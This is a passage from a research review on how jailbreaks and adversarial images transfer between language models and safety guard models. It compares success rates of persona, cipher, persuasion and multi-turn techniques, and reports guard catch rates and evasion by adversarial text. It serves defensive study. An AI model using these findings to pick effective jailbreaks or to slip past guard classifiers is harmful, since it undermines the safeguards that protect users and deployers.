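The distinction between pictures and text isn't clean. Two models can receive the same picture file, just as they can receive the same sentence, and each model also converts words into internal numbers. In the proof, the picture is $x$, and the encoder and connector are part of $\phi$. If two vision-language models computed the same function of pictures, adversarial pictures would transfer perfectly between them. The proof alone therefore can't explain why they don't. The explanation also depends on the claim that different connectors make models respond differently to unusual pictures,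 which is supported by the experiments on training order and on bypassing the connector.

An attack that uses a model's internals to choose a picture is not a representation-space attack if the target still receives an ordinary picture file. For example, *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, 2019) reported that picture files chosen for their effect on one classifier's internal features fooled other classifiers more often than those made by earlier methods.

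Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, found evidence that private connectors may not be the only obstacle to transfer. They attacked Chameleon, a Meta model that has no connector of this kind. It turns both pictures and text into discrete symbols and learns from both kinds of data from the start. Images made for the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon did not break the 30-billion-parameter version on any test request. On LLaVA, an unrelated model with a connector, they raised the success rate only from 8.8% to 10%. The best text suffix made for the same Chameleon model raised it to 41.3%, although another lowered it slightly, to 7.5%.

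The counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the larger Chameleon resisted nearly every attack. Even the best text suffix succeeded on only 6.3% of requests. Some of the images also stopped working when the researchers removed a modification they had made to the source model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two Chameleon models represent images too differently for attacks to transfer, but they did not measure this.

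Without such measurements, the theory is hard to refute, because one can attribute any failure to poor alignment and any success to good alignment. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) has the same problem with speech. It examines whether text jailbreaks still work when software reads them aloud to models that accept audio, and it treats failures as a sign that a model's text and audio representations are not aligned, so failures don't contradict its analysis. However, it also reports measurements showing that the two kinds of representation drift apart in a model on which the spoken versions worked much less well. A fair test for images would measure how similar two models' representations are after the connector and predict the outcome before trying the attack. Frequent transfer between models with dissimilar representations would count against the theory, as would frequent failure between models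 with closely matching ones.

Within a single model, image and text attacks seem to have something in common. Rando and colleagues tested a defence that changes a model's internal representations and was trained only on text attacks. Images made specifically to defeat the defended model succeeded on at most 10% of requests, compared with up to 72.5% without the defence. The defence also often made the model produce gibberish, so part of the gain came with a loss of usefulness.

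### Newer reports of transfer

Adversarial images can transfer more widely than the earlier work suggested. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that subtly altered pictures made ten leading commercial models identify things that were not there, with an average success rate of 77.1%. These pictures cause misperception, as adversarial examples for classifiers do, and are not universal jailbreaks. Still, they show that a private connector doesn't block every adversarial image. One possible reason is that training forces every connector to preserve what a picture shows, so a false scene survives the conversion, while a pattern that happens to disable one model's refusals may not.

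Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, come closer to contradicting the original finding. They made images using one open model and tested them on five others, including models from different developers, and on three commercial models. Their attack also reworded the requests. The table gives average attack success rates on the models not used to make the images.

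| Test | Plain request | Image and reworded request |
|---|---|---|
| Five open models, first set of requests | 41% | 71% |
| Five open models, second set | 6% | 52% |
| Five open models, third set | 35% | 59% |
| Three commercial models, milder requests | 20% | 32% |

The rewording accounts for some of the increase. Cui and colleagues also tried the reworded requests without the image on four of the open models. With the second set of requests, the average success rate was about 6% for plain requests, about 26% with the rewording alone, and 58% with both the rewording and the image. Most of the effect of rewording came from one model, LLaVA, where success rose from 21% to 91% without the image. With the first set, the rewording made almost no difference on average, but the image raised success from 41% to 72%, so the image did contribute to transfer.

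An older method that Cui and colleagues ran for comparison transferred poorly, as Schaeffer's team would have predicted. With the first set of requests, it succeeded 98% of the time on its source model but only 20% on the others, less than plain requests achieved. Cui and colleagues attribute such failures to images that fit one source model too closely. Their own images contained shapes resembling text, and they suggest that many models recognise these shapes because they have learned to read text in images. This explanation is consistent with the idea that an unrestricted image offers too much freedom, and with a looser version of Gupta's account, in which transfer depends on whether different models interpret a pattern in the same way.

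Schaeffer and colleagues had said they were not claiming that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. The newer results suggest that the near-total lack of transfer in 2024 was partly due to how researchers made the images and was not a fixed property of vision-language models. Transfer remains uneven, though, and in October 2026 *Jailbreak Connectivity*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, still listed transfer as a weakness of existing image attacks. The three commercial models in Cui's test were small or old, and the success rate on them rose by only 10 to 14 percentage points, so the result is weak evidence of how well the leading products of late 2026 would resist such attacks.

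## Twenty open-weight models: transfer follows similarity of internal representations

If attacks transfer because models represent their inputs in similar ways, measuring how similar two models' representations are should help predict which jailbreaks they share. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, tested this prediction with text jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and inspect. The most similar pairs of models always had closely related failures, but so did some dissimilar pairs.

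All 20 models date from 2024 and come from three families: seven versions of Meta's Llama 3, seven of Google's Gemma and six of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The smallest has 500 million parameters and the largest 70 billion. Angell and colleagues applied 33 published jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and had every model answer each prompt ten times. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded the roughly two million answers. The researchers tested the models without the separate classifiers that many commercial products add.

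### How well a prompt works

The judge scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for an answer that fully helped with the harmful request. With ten scores $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$ for a prompt, the researchers defined two measures:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j \qquad\qquad \text{success} = \max(s_1, \dots, s_{10})$$

A prompt that gets nine refusals and one complete answer has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. Angell and colleagues used strength to measure how well a prompt worked on the source model, and counted it as breaking the target model if its success there reached about 0.5.

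Repeating each prompt matters because a model's answers vary so much. For nearly one in five prompts, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a single answer could have been either a perfect refusal or a complete failure. Taking the highest of ten scores is a lenient standard for deciding that a prompt works, though, because a prompt that works on 7% of attempts has about a 52% chance of working at least once in ten. In a talk on the research, Angell (2026) said that ten answers were still "nowhere near enough", because even a one-in-a-million failure will occur once enough people use a product.

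Relying on one judge could make transfer look more common than it is. If GPT-4o-mini misclassifies a certain kind of harmless answer as harmful, any two models that give such answers will appear to fail on the same prompts. Angell and colleagues reduced this risk with a grading method that checks whether an answer is useful as well as compliant. Weaker judges had counted many empty answers as successes.

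### How alike two models are

To compare the models, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts. Each model turns a prompt into a list of internal numbers, and prompts that the model represents in similar ways get lists that lie close together. For every prompt, the researchers found the 100 others with the closest lists and drew a link to each, which produced a graph, or network of links, for each model. The similarity of two models is the number of links that appear in both graphs, divided by the number that appear in at least one:

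$$\text{similarity}(A, B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

Suppose two small graphs have four links each and share three of them. Together they contain five different links, three shared and one more from each graph, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. In the study, each graph had a million links. Two graphs with randomly chosen neighbours would score about 0.005. A score of 0.5 means that two-thirds of each model's links also appear in the other's graph. Angell and colleagues rarely saw scores above 0.5.

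Because the measure depends only on which prompts are neighbours, it works for models of different sizes, and rotating all of a model's representations leaves the score unchanged. Ignoring rotation is appropriate here because a prompt affects two networks that differ only by a rotation equally. It would be a flaw in a study of attacks made directly on internal representations, which Gupta and colleagues showed can fail between such networks. The choice of layer is a more serious concern. The researchers measured each model 80% of the way through because that layer predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relation look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

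They used harmless prompts so that the measure would not just record whether two models refuse the same requests. A listener at Angell's talk objected that refusal training can transform a model's behaviour while hardly changing its representations. The model would then count as nearly identical before and after training, even though only one version refuses harmful requests. Angell accepted that such a counterexample was possible, but argued that a correlation is more impressive when the measure leaves out harmful prompts. The objection matters somewhat in practice, because Meade and colleagues' copy of Llama 2 had the original's refusals without its resistance to suffixes. The two would probably have scored as highly similar, since they came from the same base model.

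### Which models failed together

Angell and colleagues then asked how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted whether it would break another (the target). They scored the predictions with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that broke the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that did not. For example, two prompts that broke the target might have strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 on the source, while two that failed have strengths of 0.5 and 0.1. The successful prompt is stronger in three of the four possible pairings of a success with a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1.

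The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs of source and target. The researchers averaged the two directions to get 190 comparisons, 57 of them between models of the same family. No pair with high similarity had weak transfer by this measure. Pairs with low similarity varied widely, and some had strong transfer. Angell described the relation as a loose correlation. Developers should therefore expect their model to share the weaknesses of models it closely resembles internally, but they cannot assume that low similarity protects it.

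The use of AUROC may explain some of the high transfer scores between dissimilar models. AUROC does not depend on how often the target fails overall, so a weak target does not automatically appear to share the source's failures. But unlike Chang and colleagues' analysis, it does not correct for some prompts being harder for every model, so a high AUROC need not mean that two models share a particular weakness.

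Transfer followed similarity more closely among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. The six form 15 pairs, four of which are between models from the same family, so a few closely related models could account for much of the trend.

Angell and colleagues took their similarity measure from research on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same internal representation of the world. If both this hypothesis and the trend above are correct, rival companies' models would share more failures as they improve, even if the companies never exchanged data. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more of the same mistakes on exam questions.

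### Does similarity cause transfer?

Models in one family often share training data, safety training and representations, so any of these could explain the correlation. To test similarity more directly, Angell and colleagues trained models to imitate others on harmless prompts. Jailbreaks then transferred more often from the imitator to the model it imitated.

The final abstract of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* says that imitation "systematically increases" transfer, while an abstract on the conference's website says "causally increases". The milder wording fits the evidence better, because the test covered three pairs of models and a model that learns to imitate another may pick up its style of answering along with its representations. Imitation can also pass on resistance. Angell described a Qwen model that was easily jailbroken with one role-play technique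 but began to refuse it after imitating a Llama model that resisted it. Angell was wary of drawing a broad conclusion from a single technique.

Angell and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and that gaps in safety training are not the whole explanation. The two explanations are harder to separate than this suggests. If two models represent text in nearly the same way and receive safety training on similar examples, the training may generalise to the same new prompts in both models and fail on the same others. Similar representations would then predict transfer, even though each failure was a gap in safety training.

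Which of these explanations is right affects what developers should do. If the fault lies in the representations, more refusal training will not remove it, so Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers outside the model. However, such classifiers are often language models themselves, with representations learned from much the same text. The experiments on the 20 models cannot show whether classifiers would fail on different prompts from the models they protect.

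### Personas and ciphers

Angell and colleagues found that persona techniques transferred far more often than ciphers. Persona techniques ask the model to play a character, or present the request as coming from an expert or serving a respectable purpose. Ciphers disguise the request by encoding it or altering its spelling. The researchers suggest that persona prompts work through ordinary language, which models represent in similar ways, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

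A simpler explanation for some of the difference is that a model may not understand the cipher. In the talk, Angell described a model that misread a garbled request and offered harmless advice on a related subject. The judge would give that answer a low score, even though the model's safety training didn't produce it. Models as small as 500 million parameters are especially likely to misread such text. Ciphers might therefore transfer better between today's much more capable models, unless safety training now covers ciphers.

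Not all persona techniques work on every model, either. The role-play technique in the Qwen example was among the most successful in the study, but Angell recalls that it worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models. Results for persona techniques as a group are therefore weak evidence of whether a particular one will work on a given product.

### Thirteen techniques across seven developers

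The contrast between personas and ciphers also appears in a test with a wider range of developers. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research with its own experiments, tried 13 techniques on ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. They measured how evenly each technique's success was spread across the models, using a formula that economists apply to market shares. If $\alpha_i$ is the technique's success rate on model $i$, the concentration index is

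$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{10}\alpha_j}\right)^2$$

A technique that works equally well on all ten models scores 0.10, one that works equally well on five and never on the others scores 0.20, and one that works on a single model scores 1. All 13 techniques scored between 0.11 and 0.16, so each seems to work on almost all of the models.

The success rates on individual models are less uniform. One technique with an index of 0.16 succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four, including those from Anthropic and Google. The index also doesn't measure how often a technique works, so a technique that succeeds 1% of the time on every model gets the same score as one that always succeeds. The index is therefore of little use without the success rates.

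The index describes techniques, which Xu and colleagues applied separately to each model. In another experiment, they tested whether prompts made using four source models (DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) transferred to three targets (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B). The table compares the two experiments for seven of the techniques. The transfer ratio is the success rate on the target divided by that on the source, averaged over pairs of models.

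| Kind of technique | Success on ten models | Concentration index | Success after transfer | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by the model's output probabilities | 58% | 0.16 | 43% | 0.46 |
| Persuasion | 49% | 0.12 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Conversation over several turns | 61% | 0.11 | 31% | 0.62 |
| Rewording by another model | 50% | 0.12 | 28% | 1.34 |
| Use of other languages | 30% | 0.14 | 19% | 0.95 |
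| Variations on fixed templates | 52% | 0.14 | 8% | 0.31 |
| Cipher | 27% | 0.16 | 4% | 0.14 |

The cipher transferred worst of all 13 techniques. It was weaker than persuasion to begin with, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, because persuasion kept 90% of its success after transfer and the cipher kept only 14%. Prompts in other languages kept nearly all of their success, which fits Angell and colleagues' explanation, because a foreign language is unusual input but still ordinary language. The cipher's success rate also varied widely across the ten models, from 0.5% on OpenAI's o1-mini to 68% on Mistral-7B. It was 42.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which resisted most techniques well.

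The guided search had the highest transfer rate, 43%, although it failed almost completely on four of the ten models. The three targets were all open models and included none of those four. Against better-defended targets, the guided search might have had the lowest rate. Some sources and targets also had the same developer, which makes transfer between them less surprising.

Three techniques had average transfer ratios above 1, meaning that their prompts worked better on the targets than on the source models used to make them. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the source is better defended than the target, so a prompt that fails on the source can still break the target. The highest ratio, 2.62, came from a technique whose prompts succeeded on the targets only 11% of the time, so it mainly reflects how rarely the prompts worked on the sources. It also does not show that the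 models share a failure, because the same prompts may not have broken both.

These asymmetries are a reason for caution about Angell and colleagues' 190 comparisons, which average the two directions of transfer. A strong model and a weak one can have a respectable average even if prompts transfer well in only one direction. For a company that wants to know whether a competitor's failure threatens its own product, only transfer from the competitor's model to its own matters.

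### Pushing representations apart

Wertheizer and colleagues designed a defence based on the idea that shared representations let jailbreaks transfer. It pushes a model's representations of harmful prompts away from another model's. Jailbreak suffixes from other models succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on each of the five models they defended, and never on two of them. Only Mistral-7B had much room to improve before the defence.

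These figures depend partly on human judgement. The defended models often gave what Wertheizer and colleagues call hollow compliance, a fluent answer that appears to meet the harmful request but contains nothing usable, such as a description of an invented device. Automated judges flagged some of these answers as jailbreaks, but the researchers read them and decided they were not.

The defence also partly protected against attackers with full access to the defended model, lowering their success rate in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model and raising it in none. Attacks that changed the meaning of a request were sometimes harder to stop. One still succeeded 42% of the time on Llama-3-8B, down from 50% without the defence. A defence that works mainly against machine-made suffixes leaves an important gap, because ordinary-language techniques transfer best between models.

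The change in similarity may not explain why the suffixes failed, since they also failed when Mistral was trained without the part of the method that pushes representations apart. Without that part, the similarity between Mistral's and the other model's representations of harmful prompts was 0.58, compared with 0.28 under the full method, on a scale where 1 means an identical arrangement.

Wertheizer and colleagues' correlations also complicate the theory. Within model families, more similar models tended to share more suffixes, with a rank correlation of 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Between families, more similar models tended to share fewer, with a correlation of −0.34. The correlation reversed in the same way under three other measures of similarity.

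This doesn't directly contradict the results from the 20 models. Wertheizer and colleagues used suffixes instead of 33 varied techniques, measured similarity on harmful prompts instead of harmless ones, and compared success rates, which depend heavily on how weak the target is. Mistral-7B was by far the easiest target, so if its representations were unlike those of the other families, that alone could make the correlation negative. But the reversal means that similarity scores don't yet reliably predict whether a jailbreak will transfer from one company's model to another's.

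We would also expect a high correlation within a family if shared data or shared safety training caused both the similarity and the transfer. Comparing finished models cannot separate these causes, because any two differ in many ways at once. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the same pretraining with the same data and changing only the random starting values.

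## One hundred and fifty small models: repeated training runs fail on different prompts

Chang and colleagues found that models with the same design, data and safety training still fail on noticeably different jailbreaks if they come from separate pretraining runs.

The base models come from DataDecide, a public collection from the research institute Ai2. The main comparison uses its models with 1 billion parameters, which were pretrained three times on each of 25 mixtures of text. The three runs differ only in their seed, a number that fixes the random starting values and the order of the data. Chang's team gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

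They then collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, more than 9 million in all. A guard model called WildGuard classified each response as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals, and its failure rates on all the prompts make up its vulnerability profile. The researchers compared models by correlating their profiles.

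### Correcting for noise

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. A model that fails on a prompt half the time might fail 7 times in one batch of 20 and 12 times in the next, so even two identical models would not have perfectly correlated profiles. To measure this noise, the researchers split each model's responses into two halves and calculated a profile from each. If the two half-profiles correlate at $h$, the reliability of the full profile is

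$$\rho = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

This is higher than $h$ because the full profile uses twice as many responses. The corrected correlation between models A and B is their observed correlation $r$ divided by the geometric mean of their reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}}$$

On one data mixture, for example, the profiles had reliabilities of about 0.945, and models from the same run had an observed correlation of 0.930. Dividing 0.930 by 0.945 gives a corrected correlation of 0.984.

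A further experiment suggests that the correction removes about the right amount of noise. The team repeated the safety training of twelve models, changing only how they divided the work among processors. The observed correlation between each model and its repeat averaged 0.945, and the correction raised this average to 0.9999.

### The run matters more than the data

The table gives the average corrected correlations. The last column covers only the HarmBench prompts, after the correction for template strength and request difficulty.

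| What the two models share | All prompts | HarmBench, template and request effects removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 0.946 |
| Data only | 0.811 | 0.421 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.365 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The run mattered more than the data on all 25 mixtures, although Chang and colleagues had predicted that the data would matter at least as much. The least similar pair from the same run correlated at 0.966, while the most similar pair from separate runs on the same data correlated at 0.857.

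Removing the template and request effects greatly reduces the agreement between separate runs on the same data. Models from the same run keep nearly all of their agreement, so they also share specific weaknesses.

Unusual data can make a bigger difference. One mixture kept only the top 3% of documents ranked by a text classifier. Models trained on it had a correlation of just 0.647 with models trained on other mixtures.

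### Repeating a run from the same seed

To test whether the seed determines a model's weaknesses, the researchers pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed. The resulting models correlated at 0.844 across the original and the two reruns, not far above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds on that mixture. Sharing only the starting values or only the order of the data made no detectable difference.

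Runs with the same seed diverge because calculations on graphics processors are not perfectly repeatable. In one test, their weights already differed slightly after the first training step. By the end of a full run, the distance in weights between the original and its first rerun was 94% of the distance between the original and a run with a different seed. Even if a developer repeats a pretraining run exactly, it should therefore expect a model with somewhat different weaknesses.

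Chang's team also compared the refusal directions inside models trained on one of the mixtures. These directions were almost the same for models from the same run, with an average cosine similarity of 0.947, but nearly at right angles for models from separate runs, at −0.021. One would expect this if each run arranges its internal numbers differently, as in Gupta and colleagues' proof.

Whether two models fail on the same prompts seems to depend on how far each prompt lies along each model's own refusal direction. A different arrangement alone doesn't make them fail on different prompts. The researchers edited models so that each prompt lay as far along that direction as it did in a model from another run. In the first three pairs, this raised the correlation between the two models' profiles from 0.80–0.84 to about 0.90. Across all twelve pairs, it closed about half of the gap to models from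 the same run. When the researchers assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the profiles became less alike. At least in these small models, this one number per prompt therefore accounts for about half of the difference between runs.

### Different safety data

Because all 150 models learned to refuse from the same examples, the researchers repeated the safety training on one mixture, using the same number of examples from other public collections instead. Which run a model came from mattered about as much as before. Models from the same run correlated at 0.966, and models from separate runs correlated at 0.788.

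Correlations were much lower between models trained on different safety datasets. Two such models correlated at 0.558 if they came from the same pretraining run and at 0.470 if they came from different runs. Changing the safety data lowered the correlation more than repeating the pretraining did, contrary to another of the team's predictions. Chang and colleagues limit their conclusion to models with the same safety training. Rival vendors use separate runs and usually different safety data, so 0.470 is probably a better guide to their products than 0.779. Even that may be too high, because the models in this comparison still shared their pretraining data, architecture and last stage of training.

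Nearly all of the drop came from one source of prompts, a public test set called WildJailbreak. Models from the same run with different safety data correlated at 0.390 on WildJailbreak prompts and 0.821 on HarmBench. The original safety data included WildJailbreak training examples, but the replacement did not. On HarmBench, sharing a run mattered more than sharing safety data, since models from separate runs with the same safety data correlated at 0.773. Which matters more may therefore depend on whether the safety data covers the kind of prompt in the test.

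### Size and judging

The effect of the run also appears in smaller models. On one mixture, the gap between pairs from the same run and pairs from separate runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. It is unclear whether the gap shrinks as models grow. When WildGuard judged whether responses were harmful instead of whether they were refusals, the gap increased with model size, from 0.064 to 0.165.

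These results are a weak basis for predictions about commercial models, which are far larger and better defended. On the same mixture, the 1-billion-parameter models complied with 22 to 30% of plain harmful requests, by the judge's count. All the models have the same architecture. Testing larger models would take a lot of compute, because the comparison needs several complete pretraining runs and one run at 7 billion parameters takes about 15,000 GPU-hours.

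WildGuard also overcounted failures. It put the average failure rate at 52.8%, which the researchers corrected to 27.8% after checking a sample by hand. Nearly all the errors were refusals counted as compliance. The overcounting matters less for the correlations than for the failure rates, because multiplying all of a model's failure rates by the same factor doesn't change its correlations.

The judge could also make models from the same run look more alike than they are, because these models often write nearly identical responses and the judge may make the same mistake on both. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. Their labels gave a correlation of 0.635 between models from the same run and 0.479 between models from separate runs, without the correction for noise. This gap of 0.156 was smaller than the 0.203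 from WildGuard's labels on the same responses, and its 95% interval was wide, from 0.036 to 0.294. The judge may have exaggerated the gap, but it probably didn't create it.

### Attacks carry over better than rankings

An attacker who reuses successful prompts would do almost as well against a model from a new training run. For each model, Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts on which it failed most often and measured how often other models failed on them. Models from separate runs on the same data failed 93.1% as often as the original model, and models trained on different data failed 91.9% as often. If failures did not carry over at all, the figure would have been between 50 and 60%, because the judge counted about half of all responses as failures.

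A tester who ranks attacks would see a much bigger change. The most effective of the 91 HarmBench templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. Chance would give about 1%.

Both results can be true because many templates have similar success rates. Suppose two templates succeed 95% and 93% of the time on one model, and 88% and 91% of the time on another. Both still work well, but their order has reversed. Even when one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from a separate run, compared with 2.2% on a model from the same run. A company that tests a newly pretrained model with only last year's best attacks could therefore miss the ones that now work best.

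The researchers also counted reliably vulnerable prompts, those on which a model fails at least nine times in ten. The carry-over rate is the probability that a prompt that is reliably vulnerable for one model is also reliably vulnerable for another. Comparing this rate with chance requires knowing what share of prompts are reliably vulnerable for a single model. We can calculate that by taking the share that are reliably vulnerable for both models in a pair, which an appendix lists, and dividing it by the carry-over rate. For models from the same run, the result is 0.162/0.750, or 21.6%, and the other pairs give almost the same figure.

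| What the two models share | Reliably vulnerable in both | Carry-over rate | Carry-over compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 16.2% | 75.0% | 3.5 times |
| Data only | 13.2% | 60.9% | 2.8 times |
| Neither | 12.7% | 58.7% | 2.7 times |

Even models from the same run reach only 75%, mainly because many failure rates lie close to the 90% threshold. In 240,825 comparisons between such models, only one prompt made one model fail at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%. If 75% is the practical ceiling and 21.6% is chance, models trained on different data get about 70% of the way from chance to the ceiling. Some of this transfer reflects prompts that are hard for every model, because these rates don't correct for difficulty. But only about 0.4% of prompts, roughly a dozen, reliably caused failures in all 150 models.

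The differences between runs are somewhat useful for defense. The team tested pairs of models that refused a request if either model would. Pairing models from separate runs reduced the share of reliably vulnerable prompts 1.28 times as much as pairing models from the same run, without a detectable increase in refusals of harmless requests. The team had predicted 1.5 times.

### Identifying a run by its failures

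A model's vulnerability profile is distinctive enough to identify the pretraining run it came from. Chang and colleagues used one model from each run as a reference, then matched the run's other model to the reference with the most similar profile. They identified the correct run in all 75 cases, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. They were less accurate at identifying the data mixture, getting 24 of 50 cases right, where guessing would get 2.

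An outside tester might use this method to check whether two products share a base model. That would help with cases like the suspiciously similar Google and Writer models that Kim and colleagues found. The method works much less well if the products had different safety training. After the safety data changed, the method identified the right run only 14% of the time with 50 prompts. With the full set of prompts, it identified all twelve models, but by small margins.

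Data seems to have more influence on how often a model fails than on which prompts it fails on. It accounted for 49% of the variation in average failure rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety training. These shares are uncertain and depend on the judge. With another guard model, Qwen3Guard, as the judge, the data accounted for 23% and the run for 49%.

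### Why similar models can still share failures

These findings are compatible with the evidence from Angell and colleagues that models with similar internal representations share jailbreaks, unless training two models on the same data always gives them similar representations. The refusal directions suggest that separate runs differ internally, but the runs could still score as similar on Angell's measure, which ignores rotation. Applying that measure to the 150 models, whose weights are public, would be a direct test. If similarity explains transfer, pairs of models from the same run should score much higher than pairs from separate runs.

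Models in a commercial family may often share a base model or a teacher (a model whose answers the developer used as training examples), which would fit the results of both studies. The 20 models in Angell's study include successive releases of the same size, such as Gemma 7B and Gemma 1.1 7B, or Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. If the later release reused the earlier one's base model, the two would resemble a pair from the same run in Chang's study, with similar representations and similar failures. Sharing a teacher could have a similar but weaker effect. In Angell's imitation experiment, training a student for a single pass on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts, mixed with some of the student's own refusals, increased transfer.

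Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Kim's team found that models from the same developer make more of the same mistakes on exam questions. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026), which tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. The models' errors were strongly correlated overall, at about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Estimating quantities is very different from refusing harmful requests, but the result is a reason not to treat a shared brand as proof of shared weaknesses. A vendor that hears of a jailbreak in another product would learn more by checking whether its own product uses the same base model and whether the safety training of both covered the same kinds of prompt.

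## Separate guard models: do independently built classifiers miss the same inputs?

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels another model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. A company can put one maker's guard in front of another maker's model, or run several guards together in the hope that one catches what another misses. This works less well the more often the guards miss the same inputs. The most direct evidence comes from general chat models instructed to act as guards. They missed many of the same inputs, even when the models came from different vendors.

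### Why guards might share blind spots

Most guards are small language models that developers fine-tune on labelled examples. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 600 million parameters. Each training example contains an instruction, a safety policy and the text to judge. The network turns these into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts the list into a probability for each label. Training penalises the guard by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.1 when $p$ is 90% and about 2.3 when $p$ is 10%. In use, the guard blocks any text whose probability of being unsafe exceeds a chosen threshold.

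Developers of guard models often start from the same data and existing models. Pham and colleagues took their examples from four public datasets and started from Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's existing guard. NVIDIA's Aegis Guard is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama Guard, and *ThinkGuard* (2025) reports that the two behave much alike. Many guards also use similar lists of hazards, such as violence and hate speech, and developers have little reason to collect examples of a harm that isn't on their list.

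Guards disagree partly because their makers write different policies, set different thresholds and, for guards that check pictures, use different image encoders. Two guards can rank prompts in the same order of danger and still disagree about many of them because one has a lower threshold.

### Nineteen guards compared

The broadest comparison is *POLY-GUARD* by Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), which covers 19 guards. The researchers extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from official policy documents in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. For each rule, language models wrote examples that break it and similar but harmless ones. The table shows the share of harmful examples that each of seven guards caught in five areas.

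| Guard | Maker | Messaging | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | IBM | 81.6% | 86.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% | 90.0% |
| WildGuard | Ai2 | 85.1% | 77.1% | 63.8% | 50.3% | 86.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 54.8% | 60.6% | 65.8% | 29.0% | 75.9% |
| Aegis Defensive | NVIDIA | 70.6% | 60.9% | 36.2% | 56.1% | 80.8% |
| Bedrock Guardrail | Amazon | 27.9% | 53.0% | 33.1% | 37.4% | 79.7% |
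| ShieldGemma (9B) | Google | 29.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 22.7% | 51.9% |
| Azure Content Safety | Microsoft | 12.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

All 19 guards did poorly on code generation, where the harmful examples included insecure programming and biased software. None caught more than 56.1% of them. The guards differed most on finance and law, partly because their makers set out to detect different things. Microsoft's service, for example, screens mainly for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, which don't include insider trading.

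A high catch rate can also be misleading. Llama Guard 2 caught 86.6% of the harmful legal examples, more than any other guard. But its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flagged examples that are harmful, suggests that it also flagged about nine in ten of the harmless ones. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 caught between 44% and 53% of harmful examples in every area, with F1 scores close to 50 out of 100, which is about what random guessing would achieve. Its average F1 score was still higher than the larger version's. Kang and colleagues cite this as evidence that bigger guards aren't always better, but the evidence is weak if the smaller guard is close to guessing.

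These averages don't show whether the guards miss the same inputs. WildGuard and the larger Granite Guardian each missed about half of the harmful code examples, but they could have missed the same half or opposite halves.

Kang and colleagues also added adversarial text to examples that the five strongest guards had all caught. The guards then missed between 19.8% (WildGuard) and 92.8% (the larger Granite Guardian) of the altered examples. MDJudge 2 missed 77.6%, so if the guards received the same altered examples, it and Granite Guardian must both have missed at least 70.4% of them. But an overlap of 72% would be expected if their failures were unrelated, so this minimum doesn't show that the two guards share a particular weakness.

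### Item-by-item comparisons

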